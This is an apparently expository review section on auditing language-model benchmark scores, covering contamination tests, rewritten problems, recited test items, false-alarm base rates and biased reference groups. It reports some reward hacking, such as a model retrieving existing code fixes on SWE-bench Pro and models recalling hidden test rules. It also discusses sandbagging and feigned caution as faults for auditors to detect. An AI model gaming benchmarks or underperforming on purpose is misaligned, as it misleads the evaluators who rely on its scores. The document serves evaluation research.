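In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel analyzed how 114 models answered 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, divided into 32 topics or other subsets. Three test science and mathematics. The other four are preference benchmarks, in which a model picks the best of two or more responses to a request. Six of the 114 models were reward models, which developers use to score other models' answers during training.

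Land and Bikel fitted the four-parameter version of IRT to all the answers. They then kept the item values fixed and estimated a separate ability for each model on each subset. A weak prior kept these estimates finite when a model got everything in a small subset right. The deviation for a model m on a subset s is

Δθ(m, s) = θ(m, s) − the model's average θ over all subsets.

Subtracting a model's average score from each of its scores removes its overall level and leaves its relative strengths and weaknesses. The reward models scored above their own averages on the preference benchmarks and below them on the factual ones, typically by 0.2 to 0.5. This is ordinary specialization, since reward models are meant to compare responses.

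The suspicious result came from items whose official answers are probably wrong. Land and Bikel fitted each item's curve twice, once with a ceiling of 1, where a sufficiently able model almost always gives the official answer, and once with a ceiling of 0, where it almost never does. The second curve fits better when the strongest models tend not to give the official answer. Land and Bikel listed the 874 items where this happened as suspected errors. Among the 200 most suspicious items, a panel of strong models judged the official answer wrong in 95% of those with a clear best answer.

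One reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with the official answer on 78% of the suspected errors in the preference benchmarks. The other reward models agreed on 38%, which is below chance because most of these items have two options.

A high score can come from ability or from exposure to the answers. On an item with a wrong official answer, ability makes a model less likely to give that answer, while exposure makes it more likely. Agreement with errors is therefore harder to explain without exposure than a high score is. It would also be hard to notice in the total score. Suspected errors made up less than 7% of the preference items, so agreeing with 78% of them instead of 38% would add less than 3 points.

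An innocent explanation is still possible. Many of the errors come from mechanical labeling rules, such as marking a terse response as better because of how the benchmark's makers built the pair, and a model could have learned the same rule elsewhere. Some of the suspected errors may also be items that are labeled correctly but on which strong models make the same mistake. The comparison group is also small, with only five other reward models.

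Even if the model's training exposed it to these benchmarks, Land and Bikel can't tell how. Its developer trained it on 40 million pairs of responses from public preference datasets. The benchmarks draw on some of the same sources, so the wrong labels could have entered the training data by accident. Or the developer might have chosen synthetic data or model versions that did well on the public benchmarks. Either would teach the model the benchmarks' errors, so its answers would look the same. The training data could show which happened, but the developer has released such data only for an earlier generation of its reward models.

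### Two searches that found no clear inflation

Ho and colleagues looked for inflated scores across the industry. They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight large developers had ever publicly reported a score on it. They then used the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate each model's capability twice, once from nine optimized-for benchmarks and once from ten others. They used only benchmarks from 2024 or later because the others tended to be newer and harder than the optimized-for ones.

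The two estimates need a common scale, so one benchmark had to appear in both groups. The team repeated the analysis with different shared benchmarks. On average, estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the publicized benchmarks. The leading models improve by about 0.55 units a year, so the gap equals between two and three months of progress. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, it would raise a score of 50% to 56%.

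To test whether chance could explain the gap, the team randomly split the benchmarks into two groups 100 times for each shared benchmark. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so the gap was not statistically significant.

This test was not very sensitive. If the gaps from random splits roughly followed a normal curve, the real gap would have needed to be about 0.2 to 0.25 units, equivalent to four to six months of progress, to reach significance. A few badly inflated models would also barely change the average. If one model in twenty gained a full unit from targeted training, the average would rise by only 0.05. Ho and colleagues had also avoided collecting data on models heavily optimized for a particular benchmark, which made sense for measuring general progress but excluded some of the models most likely to have inflated scores.

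The formula would also miss an equal gain by every model on a publicized benchmark, because the gain would look the same as the benchmark being easier. Publicity is only a rough guide to what developers train for, since they may prepare for benchmarks they don't report, and practice on one kind of task can raise scores in both groups. The null result is evidence against a large average difference between the groups, but it doesn't show that developers didn't train for the publicized benchmarks.

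Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested a single pair of benchmarks. AIME is an American mathematics competition for high-school students, and its 2025 problems became public in February of that year. Models released earlier could not have trained on them. The older benchmark MATH-500 was available before any of the models in the analysis. The team fitted

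ln(y / (1 − y)) = α + β ln(m / (1 − m)) + γN,

where y is a model's score on AIME 2025, m is its score on MATH-500, and N is 1 for models released after the AIME problems and 0 for earlier ones. A positive γ means that the later models do better on AIME 2025 than their MATH-500 scores predict.

Among 90 models with comparable MATH-500 scores, γ was positive but not significant (p = 0.15). Zhang and colleagues conclude that the scores show no clear sign of inflation, though modest contamination remains possible. The test would also miss some contamination, because inflated MATH-500 scores would raise the predictions for AIME 2025 and shrink the residuals. A significant γ wouldn't have proved contamination either, since newer training methods might help more with competition problems than with easier ones.

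### Practice without leaked questions

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, showed that preparation for a type of test can raise scores substantially even if the model never sees the test's questions. They examined 56 base models on MMLU, the general knowledge test, and GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics test. From late 2023, developers' technical reports began to mention practices such as adding instructions and worked questions to the main training data. The researchers therefore compared models from before and after November 2023, using the regression

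accuracy = r + α max(0, log C − c) + θN.

Here r is the score from guessing, C is training compute, c is the point at which more compute starts to help, and N is 1 for the newer models. The coefficient θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute, which was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The researchers then trained every model on the same practice questions. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The newer models' lead nearly disappeared on both tests. The older models improved far more, which suggests that the newer ones had already been trained on similar material.

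To check this explanation, they gave the practice to some models in an all-older group. Those models then led the rest by about as much as the newer models had, and the leads disappeared again once every model had further practice.

| Comparison | Lead before equal practice | Gap after equal practice, in either direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newer over older models, MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
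| Newer over older models, GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Practiced over unpracticed older models, MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Practiced over unpracticed older models, GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |
| Newer over older models, ARC-Challenge as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| Newer over older models, HellaSwag as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The last two rows are the best evidence that leaked questions weren't the main cause. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag normally use a "cloze" format, which scores the model on which answer it gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. In that format, newer and older models at equal compute differed by about a point or less. When the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, the newer models led by more than 11 points on the same questions. Similarly, the newer models' lead on MMLU almost vanished in the cloze format. If the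 newer models had memorized the content of the questions, they should have kept much of their lead in either format.

This is targeted training, because it improves performance on a type of test more than it improves the knowledge the test is supposed to measure. Comparing two formats of the same questions would detect it, but comparing MMLU with another multiple-choice test might not, because both scores would rise.

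Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the practice to runners training at altitude before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, and don't consider it cheating. They recommend giving every model the same preparation instead of trying to detect which models had it. Outsiders can rarely do this with leading closed models, because it requires training them. The main analysis covers only base models from several years ago with up to 70 billion parameters, although 36 instruction-tuned and chat models gave similar results.

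### Fresh versions of familiar tests

A new test built to match an existing one controls for both subject and format. GSM1k, from Scale AI, is the best-known early example. Its 1,000 new problems match GSM8K's in human solve rate, number of steps and size of answers. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the leading model families showed little or no gap. Models that assigned higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to have larger gaps (r² = 0.36), which suggests memorization.

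*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that the larger drops were in some Phi and Mistral models. ConStat also found that Mistral-7B scored higher than expected on GSM8K. But a gap could have other causes, such as GSM1k being harder in some way that the matching missed, or the models being familiar with GSM8K's style.

In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) automated the writing of new problems and added controls. A language model turns each original problem into a template, one program that picks new values, and another that calculates the answer. The programs must reproduce the original answer when given the original values. The researchers then compared 16 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on the original and new problems.

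| Benchmark | Type of problem | Original problems | New versions | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | Easy, widely circulated | 94.9% | 95.2% | +0.4 points |
| Beyond-AIME | Hard, little circulated | 58.3% | 57.3% | −1.0 |
| AIME 2025 | Hard, widely circulated | 79.2% | 72.1% | −7.1 |
| AIME 2024 | Hard, widely circulated for longer | 84.5% | 70.3% | −14.2 |

All 16 models did worse on the new versions of both AIME tests. Beyond-AIME is the important control because it shows that rewriting hard problems doesn't always make them harder. GSM8K is less informative because models that can solve almost any grade-school problem gain little from remembering one.

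The error margin on the AIME 2024 drop, 11.4 to 17.0 points, reflects differences among models but not the choice of problems. There are only 30 original problems, so a 14-point drop is about four problems. If the new versions of a few problems were harder, all 16 models would score lower. Two repeats with different language models writing the new versions gave drops of 12.8 and 15.1 points for 2024 and 6.9 and 6.3 for 2025. A fault in one set of rewrites is therefore unlikely to explain the drops, but all three sets started from the same originals. Cheng and colleagues propose a stronger test that would include problems published after every model's training ended, on which there should be no drop.

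The comparison can also single out individual models. MiniMax M2 had the largest drop on both AIME 2024, where it lost 29 points, and AIME 2025. On AIME 2024, the other 15 models lost about 13 points on average, with a standard deviation of roughly 3.6, calculated from the published margin of error. MiniMax M2's drop is more than four standard deviations larger than their average. The cause might be a fragile method of solving problems rather than unusually heavy exposure to the originals.

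These results don't necessarily contradict the null result from Zhang and colleagues. Their test could miss a modest shift of about 7 points, especially if MATH-500 scores were inflated too.

Scores on software tasks have shown similar drops. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeats a comparison by Lo and Lo, whose MaxxBench makes small changes to 89 tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the originals to 62.5% on the modified tasks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. DeepSWE's creators wrote its tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the public code projects involved, which, as Epoch AI notes, limits contamination. The drops may therefore come from training on similar tasks. The changes may also have made the tasks harder, which the repeated comparison can't rule out because it had no control like Beyond-AIME.

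### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 bug-fixing tasks, each with hidden tests that check whether a fix is correct. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as two reasons for no longer reporting scores on it.

Engineers reviewed 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some hidden tests required a function name that the task never mentioned, and others checked for features the task didn't ask for. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of the benchmark is faulty, and now labels it "Flawed". The faulty tasks in OpenAI's review alone make up about 16% of the benchmark. If none of them can be solved without inside knowledge, an honest model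 could score at most about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which accounted for about 6 points of its score. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task didn't specify. GPT-5.2 mentioned the parameter in its reasoning, along with the approximate version of the software that had introduced it. Skill alone isn't enough to pass an unfair test, so passing one is better evidence of exposure than passing a fair test. The same reasoning applies to agreement with wrong answers.

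OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models about each task to see what they remembered. GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview each sometimes reproduced the original fix or specific details of the task description. Since the exposure affected models from all three companies, it might leave the correlations with other coding benchmarks largely intact. It also makes Claude's unexpectedly high scores on this benchmark harder to interpret, because recall could have raised the other models' scores as well as Claude's.

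OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which it found fewer and milder signs of contamination. But a model can get an inflated score there without having trained on the answers. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a post on the blog of the coding company Cursor, Jain reports that in 63% of its successful solutions on SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 Max retrieved the existing fix instead of working it out. Scores fell sharply when Cursor blocked access to the code's history and restricted internet access.

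### How much recited questions raise a score

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* provides unusually direct evidence of exposure to test questions. The researchers gave four open base models a few solved examples and a test question, then let each model keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often wrote out other questions from the same test, with their official answers, although none of them was in the prompt. It reproduced one programming problem complete with a spelling mistake from the original.

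ERNIE averaged 85.2% across 20 benchmarks, the highest of the four models, while the others averaged between 78% and 80%. When the researchers gave no credit for questions a model had recited, ERNIE's average fell to 68.6%, the lowest of the four. MiMo-V2.5-Base lost 5 points, and the other two models lost less than 2 points each.

The 16.6-point fall is an upper limit on the inflation from the recited questions, since ERNIE would have answered some of them correctly anyway. The published figures also let readers compare ERNIE's accuracy on recited questions with its accuracy on the rest.

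| Benchmark | Share recited | Overall score | Accuracy on recited questions | Accuracy on the rest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2% | 92% | 86% |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 98.6% | 99% | 97% |
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The differences are small, even though the recitation leaves little doubt that the model had seen the questions. Memorization may have added only a few points because ERNIE could already solve most of these problems. Or ERNIE may have memorized the other problems too, but not well enough to recite them word for word. Comparing items within the same benchmark therefore can't show how inflated the scores are, and HumanEval is especially uninformative because only six of its problems fall in the last column. New versions of the questions would be a better test.

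The same paper looks for recall of hidden tests in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out on a computer. While solving 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro mentioned rules from the hidden tests on nine, compared with one for its predecessor, Kimi K3. When the researchers asked it to list its instructions for a task about harmonizing a melody, it gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, although the instructions contained none. Knowledge of choral music could explain part of that answer, and an automatic judge counted the mentions, but these caveats explain the contrast with Kimi K3 less well.

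### Unexpectedly low scores

All of these findings involve scores that may be too high, so none shows a score profile revealing sandbagging in a released model. Sandbagging would also be harder to confirm than contamination. A contaminated model may reproduce a test question, but sandbagging leaves no comparable text, so an auditor would need to get the model to perform better.

Even an improvement after further training can mislead an auditor. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the Pythia models, an older family of open models, scored no better than guessing on MMLU at any size. After training on other multiple-choice questions, they followed about the same trend as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5. The Pythia models had probably never learned how to take a multiple-choice test, but an auditor who saw only the large, rapid improvement might suspect that they had been holding back.

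## False alarms, base rates and changes that leave correlations intact

An auditor can wrongly flag an honestly trained model because its score profile is odd, or miss a faulty one because its profile is ordinary. How often each error happens depends on how common faults are, how many checks the auditor runs and which models supply the expected scores.

### What one alarm is worth

Person-fit flagged about 90% of models with selective feigned caution and about 10% of ordinary models. If 10 of 1,000 models were faulty, a test with exactly these rates would flag 9 of them and 99 of the 990 ordinary models, so only 9 of its 108 alarms, or about 8%, would be correct.

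The calculation is simpler with odds:

odds of a fault after a flag = odds before × (detection rate / false-positive rate).

Here a flag raises the odds of targeted training from 1:99 to 9:99. A flag from this test always multiplies the odds by nine, so the odds after a flag depend on the odds before it.

| Share of models at fault | Chance of a fault after one flag | Chance after two independent flags |
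| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 8% | 45% |
| 5% | 32% | 81% |
| 30% | 79% | 97% |

The base rate in the middle row is close to Jacob and Levitt's estimate for cheating in Chicago classrooms. Contamination of popular benchmarks could be much more common than that, and deliberate sandbagging by released models could be much rarer. A positive result from the same test could therefore be fairly trustworthy evidence of contamination but nearly useless as evidence of sandbagging.

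Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe their 10% false-positive rate as a policy choice about how many genuine models an auditor is willing to re-examine needlessly. In their group of 171, that is about 17 models. A stricter cutoff would make alarms more reliable but miss more faulty models. For example, if 1% of models were faulty and the test flagged 60% of those and 1% of genuine models, 38% of alarms would be correct. But the test would miss 40% of faulty models instead of 10%.

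A clean result can also be weak evidence that a model has no fault. Person-fit caught only 35% of the runs with uniform feigned caution. If 1% of models had this fault, a model that passed would still have a 0.7% chance of having it.

### Why a second test helps less than it should

If the auditor flags a model only when two independent tests both indicate a fault, it flags about 8 of the 10 faulty models and 10 of the 990 ordinary ones. The chance that a flagged model is faulty rises from 8% to 45%, but the auditor catches 81% of faulty models instead of 90%.

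The two tests are independent if an ordinary model that fails one is no more likely than any other ordinary model to fail the other. This is rarely true, because whatever made an ordinary model look odd on the first test usually affects the second as well. A coding specialist, for example, will look odd on any test that compares coding with general knowledge. If half of the wrongly flagged models also failed the second test, about 50 ordinary models would still be flagged, and only 14% of all the models still flagged would have had targeted training.

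Some benchmarks also rank models in nearly the same order. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.96 between MMLU-Pro and BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. If a model scores unexpectedly high on both, the second result adds little evidence to the first.

A second AI judge could also make the same mistake as the first about a suspect model's answers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a small exploratory test in which four models from two companies all got the same 6 of 46 science questions wrong. Models from different companies sometimes chose the same wrong option with high confidence.

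A useful second test would not raise an alarm if the most likely innocent explanation were true. If the auditor suspects contamination but the model might be a specialist in the subject, new questions on that subject are more informative than another comparison between subjects.

### Thirty checks on one model

An auditor who compares a model's scores on 30 benchmarks with their predictions has 30 chances of a false alarm. If the checks are independent and each has a 5% false-positive rate, the chance that an ordinary model gets at least one flag is

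1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79%.

An ordinary model gets 1.5 flags on average. If the checks are correlated, the average stays the same but the flags tend to cluster in fewer models, so the 79% chance that an ordinary model gets at least one flag falls, and the chance that it gets several rises.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of checks, here from 5% to 0.17%. This keeps the chance of any false flag at 5% or below, even when the checks are correlated. If residuals are normally distributed and the auditor looks only for unexpectedly high scores, the cutoff rises from 1.6 to 2.9 standard deviations. Contamination that adds three standard deviations to a score would then trigger a flag 53% of the time instead of 91%. Contamination that adds two would trigger one 17% of the time instead of 64%.

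The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it allows some chance results among the flags and limits their expected share. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the kth with kq/m, where q is the acceptable share. It then flags the last result whose p-value is within its limit and every result before it.

Dekoninck and colleagues used this procedure, with q at 5%, to test their 20 reference models for contamination. On HellaSwag, the three smallest p-values for the comparison with new questions were 0.24%, 0.26% and 0.52%. The limits were 0.25%, 0.50% and 0.75%, so the procedure flagged all three models. A Bonferroni correction would have set a limit of 0.25% for every model and flagged only Mistral-7B. It would have narrowly missed Llama-2-Instruct-70B, whose contamination Meta had reported.

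Both corrections require counting every check, including those that go unreported. An auditor who looks through 30 residuals and reports only the largest has still run 30 checks. The corrections also guard only against gaps that arise by chance. Phi-2's gap on GSM8K remained clearly significant after correction, although the answer format probably explains it.

### Different causes of the same profile

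After ruling out chance, the auditor still has to find the cause. The table lists common causes of a score that doesn't fit the rest, with a measurement that could help identify each one.

| Cause | Follow-up measurement | Result that would point to this cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contamination | New questions of the same type and format, written after the model's training | The unexpected gain shrinks or disappears |
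| Sandbagging | The same questions presented as ordinary use, or further training on the task | The score rises much more than in comparable models |
| Specialization | Several little-known tests of the same skill | The model is unusually strong on these too |
| Answer format | The same questions in another format | The score moves toward its predicted value |
| Tool setup | A rerun of all models with the same software, tools and time limits | The gap closes |
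| Faulty judge or scoring rule | Human grading of a sample, or a different scoring rule | The suspect's score changes more than other models' scores do |
| New training method | The same practice for every model before the test, or a comparison with models trained in the same way | The gap closes |

New questions are important for detecting contamination because a developer's usual measurements can't reveal it. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that when a model trains on leaked test items, its training error falls and its benchmark score rises, just as they would with useful data. The paper recommends using either withheld versions of the benchmark or test sets built after the training data was collected. Even these can fail if the contamination also helps the model answer new questions, as Spiesberger and colleagues found on MuSR.

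Format and tool problems often show up in the raw outputs. Wang and colleagues ran InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. The scorer could use between 38.7% and 100% of a model's outputs, depending on the model. For the model at 38.7%, counting every unusable output as safe instead of unsafe would raise its score by 61 points.

A scoring rule can also hide a strength. In the same study, OpenAI's o3-mini recognized 97% of R-Judge's harmless records as harmless, more than any other model. Yet its headline score was 0.702, barely above the 0.690 a model would get by always answering "unsafe". Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on harmful and harmless records, gives that strategy only 0.5.

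Giving models the same training before a test reduces differences in preparation. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, gave 61 models identical training for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. Afterward, a single dimension described the scores almost completely. Much of the earlier disagreement between benchmarks had therefore come from unequal preparation, and a residual that remains after identical training is more likely to have another cause.

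But how well this remedy works depends on the practice material. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* notes that training the same base model on different reasoning datasets can lead to substantially different scores. Official training sets don't always help. For example, MMLU's training set consists mainly of reading comprehension, while its test covers general knowledge.

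### Faults that leave the pattern intact

A score profile shows a fault only if some scores change relative to others. In the table's example, each ordinary model scores the same on all four benchmarks, and models differ only in their overall level. Training then adds 10 points to some of one model's scores, and the auditor compares each score with the model's new average.

| Benchmarks raised by 10 points | Raised scores, relative to the average | Other scores, relative to the average |
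| --- | --- | --- |
| One | +7.5 | −2.5 |
| Two | +5 | −5 |
| Three | +2.5 | −7.5 |
| All four | 0 | No other scores |

When training raises three of the four scores, the untouched benchmark stands out most, much as AMC 2023 did for the model trained on six benchmarks. If training raises all four, or uniform sandbagging lowers all four, no score stands out. Uniform feigned caution on HarmBench was hard to detect for the same reason.

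To detect a uniform change, the auditor needs a comparison from outside the profile, such as the model's earlier results. Stored answers can reveal a change even if the model's estimated abilities stay the same. Among 8,911 pairs of models, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found 41 that a 40-item ability test couldn't distinguish on any of their eight benchmarks. The models in these pairs still gave different results on a median of 1,052 items. The team also collected new answers from 16 online services, using 500 selected items for each, and compared them with stored ones. The comparison correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. Like the ability-shift test, though, it can show only that a model has changed.

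A developer can also raise a whole group of related benchmarks without copying any questions. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a way to choose training documents that resemble benchmark examples. The method embeds a sample of documents and the benchmark examples, then ranks the documents by their closeness to the examples. A classifier trained on these rankings then predicts rankings for the full collection. With more than 14,000 examples, a document reached the top tenth only if it was among the closest 0.002% to at least one example. Even the top documents had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to their closest example, so a search for copied questions would find little.

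If this selection raises scores on all the target benchmarks by similar amounts, the correlations among them won't reveal it. The auditor needs a related benchmark that the developer didn't target. If the model has improved on that one too, it may have learned the skill from better data.

The third case is a change in something the auditor doesn't test. If the tests cover only refusal and truthfulness, a model that has become more willing to discriminate may still get normal scores. The auditor may not be able to tell from the training data what else to test, because even harmless or unrelated data has caused emergent misalignment, as Domingues and colleagues note.

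### How many dimensions leaderboards cover

Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, argues that leaderboards leave large blind spots because their scores span only about three to five effective dimensions. For k benchmarks, effective dimensionality is

d = k² / Σλ²,

where each λ is the variance captured by one principal component after every benchmark has been standardized. If one component captures everything, d is 1. If all components capture equal amounts, d is k. The formula can also be written as

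d = k / (1 + (k − 1)r²),

where r² is the average squared correlation between two different benchmarks.

| Scores analyzed | Benchmarks | d, all models | d, top half of models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, version 2 | 6 | 1.88 | 2.86 |
| Versions 1 and 2 combined | 12 | 2.11 | 4.80 |
| LiveBench | 7 | 2.63 | 4.74 |
| Epoch AI data | 31 | 7.12 | 5.71 |

The range of three to five applies only to the top halves of the first three datasets. Models in the top half differ much less in overall ability, which weakens the correlations and raises d. In the 12-benchmark data, d rises from 2.11 to 4.80 because the typical correlation (the square root of r²) falls from 0.65 to 0.37. With Epoch AI's wider range of tests, d is above five for both groups.

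A d of 4.8 also doesn't mean that there are about five abilities. Twelve benchmarks that measure one shared ability plus a lot of unrelated noise would give the same value if every correlation were 0.37. Wang reports that the findings hold up under several rules for discarding noisy components, so noise may not be the full explanation. Sha and Zhao use the same measure but treat it as an upper bound that depends on the models tested, not as a count of abilities.

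The LiveBench figure is especially weak because the top half contains only 19 models. For unrelated random scores, Sha and Zhao give an expected d of approximately

benchmarks × models / (benchmarks + models).

With 7 benchmarks and 19 models, this is 5.1, close to the observed 4.74, so these scores provide little evidence of a few shared dimensions.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted missing scores best with two dimensions, even across 133 benchmarks. But with fewer than a quarter of the scores available, a weak third dimension could exist and be too hard to estimate to improve the predictions.

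The basic argument about blind spots doesn't depend on the exact number. Wang proves that more benchmarks can narrow uncertainty about the abilities they measure, but two models with identical scores can still differ greatly in abilities that no benchmark measures. Adding questions to the existing tests doesn't limit those differences.

The share of capability variation that the leaderboards miss is much less certain. If benchmarks measured randomly chosen directions, they would cover an average of d/D of the variation, where D is the total number of dimensions. Wang's three estimates of D range from 6 to 184, so with d at 4.8, coverage could be anywhere from 3% to 80%.

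Wang also split the 12 benchmarks at random into two groups of six, repeating this 500 times, and the top model differed between the groups in 92% of the splits. But the top two models were only about 0.07 standard deviations apart overall, so small differences between the groups could change the winner even without any large hidden ability.

### When the reference models mislead

Reference models can share the fault the auditor is looking for. If a share q of them have gained c points from contamination on one benchmark, the average prediction for that benchmark rises by qc. A contaminated suspect is then (1 − q)c points above its prediction, and a clean one is qc points below. If the gain is 10 points and 10% of the reference models are contaminated, the residuals are +9 and −1. If 80% are contaminated, the residuals are +2 and −8, so the clean model looks like the faulty one because its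 score is further from its prediction.

Leaving each model out in turn helps when only a few are at fault. In a regression, a model's own score pulls its prediction toward itself. If e is its residual in the full fit and h is the weight of its own score in its prediction, the residual without that model is

e / (1 − h).

With h at 0.4, a gap of 6 points grows to 10 once the auditor leaves the model out. But if 16 of 20 reference models are contaminated, excluding one of those 16 still leaves 15 contaminated models among the other 19. Dekoninck and colleagues acknowledge that their method measures contamination only relative to the level in the reference models. They argue that this is enough for choosing between models, but a relative measure can't show that any of them is clean.

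*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when two models both answer a question wrongly, they are more likely to choose the same wrong answer if they share a developer or base architecture or are similar in size. Two closely related Llama models did so in 97% of such cases. More accurate models also shared more errors, so the leading models may be the least independent reference group.

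If the residuals of n models have an average pairwise correlation of ρ, their mean is only as precise as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent models. With a correlation of 0.3, twenty models give about as much precision as three independent ones. Leaving out one model while keeping its close relatives is therefore a weak check, and the auditor should also try leaving out all models from the same family or developer.

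Measuring this dependence requires a suitable baseline. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) compares simple baselines, which adjust for each model's accuracy but treat all questions alike, with an IRT baseline that accounts for each question's difficulty and discrimination. Under a simple baseline, models can look related only because they all fail the same hard questions.

The choice of reference models can reverse a correlation. Sha and Zhao found a correlation of about +0.5 between MATH and MuSR across 4,576 models, but −0.64 in a selected group of 188, and they attribute the reversal to model size. If a model is 1.5 standard deviations above its reference group on MATH and 1.0 above on MuSR, its MuSR residual is an unremarkable 0.3 standard deviations with a correlation of +0.5, but 2.6 with −0.64. Small groups can also mislead by chance, as with the agent-safety trade-off that disappeared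 when more models were included.

The age of the models used to make predictions matters because training methods change. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models score higher than older ones at equal compute, so predicting scores from compute based on older models would make a whole generation of newer ones look inflated. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested the effect of age by predicting scores for the newest third of their models from three known scores per model. Predictions were significantly better when the method learned from the middle third than from the oldest third.

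Refitting the regression for each period corrects for this but leaves fewer reference models. If a suspect has an average score on the benchmark used for prediction, its residual must reach 1.8 standard deviations to indicate inflation at the 5% level with 20 reference models, 2.1 with eight and 3.3 with four. An auditor can instead keep all the models and include release date in the regression, but this assumes that the relation between the benchmarks hasn't otherwise changed.

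*Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) surveys methods for shortening benchmarks. If model rankings change when analysts use a different group of models, it recommends collecting more results, keeping the full benchmark or repairing it before shortening it. An auditor whose flag disappears with another reasonable reference group should also collect more results before accusing anyone.
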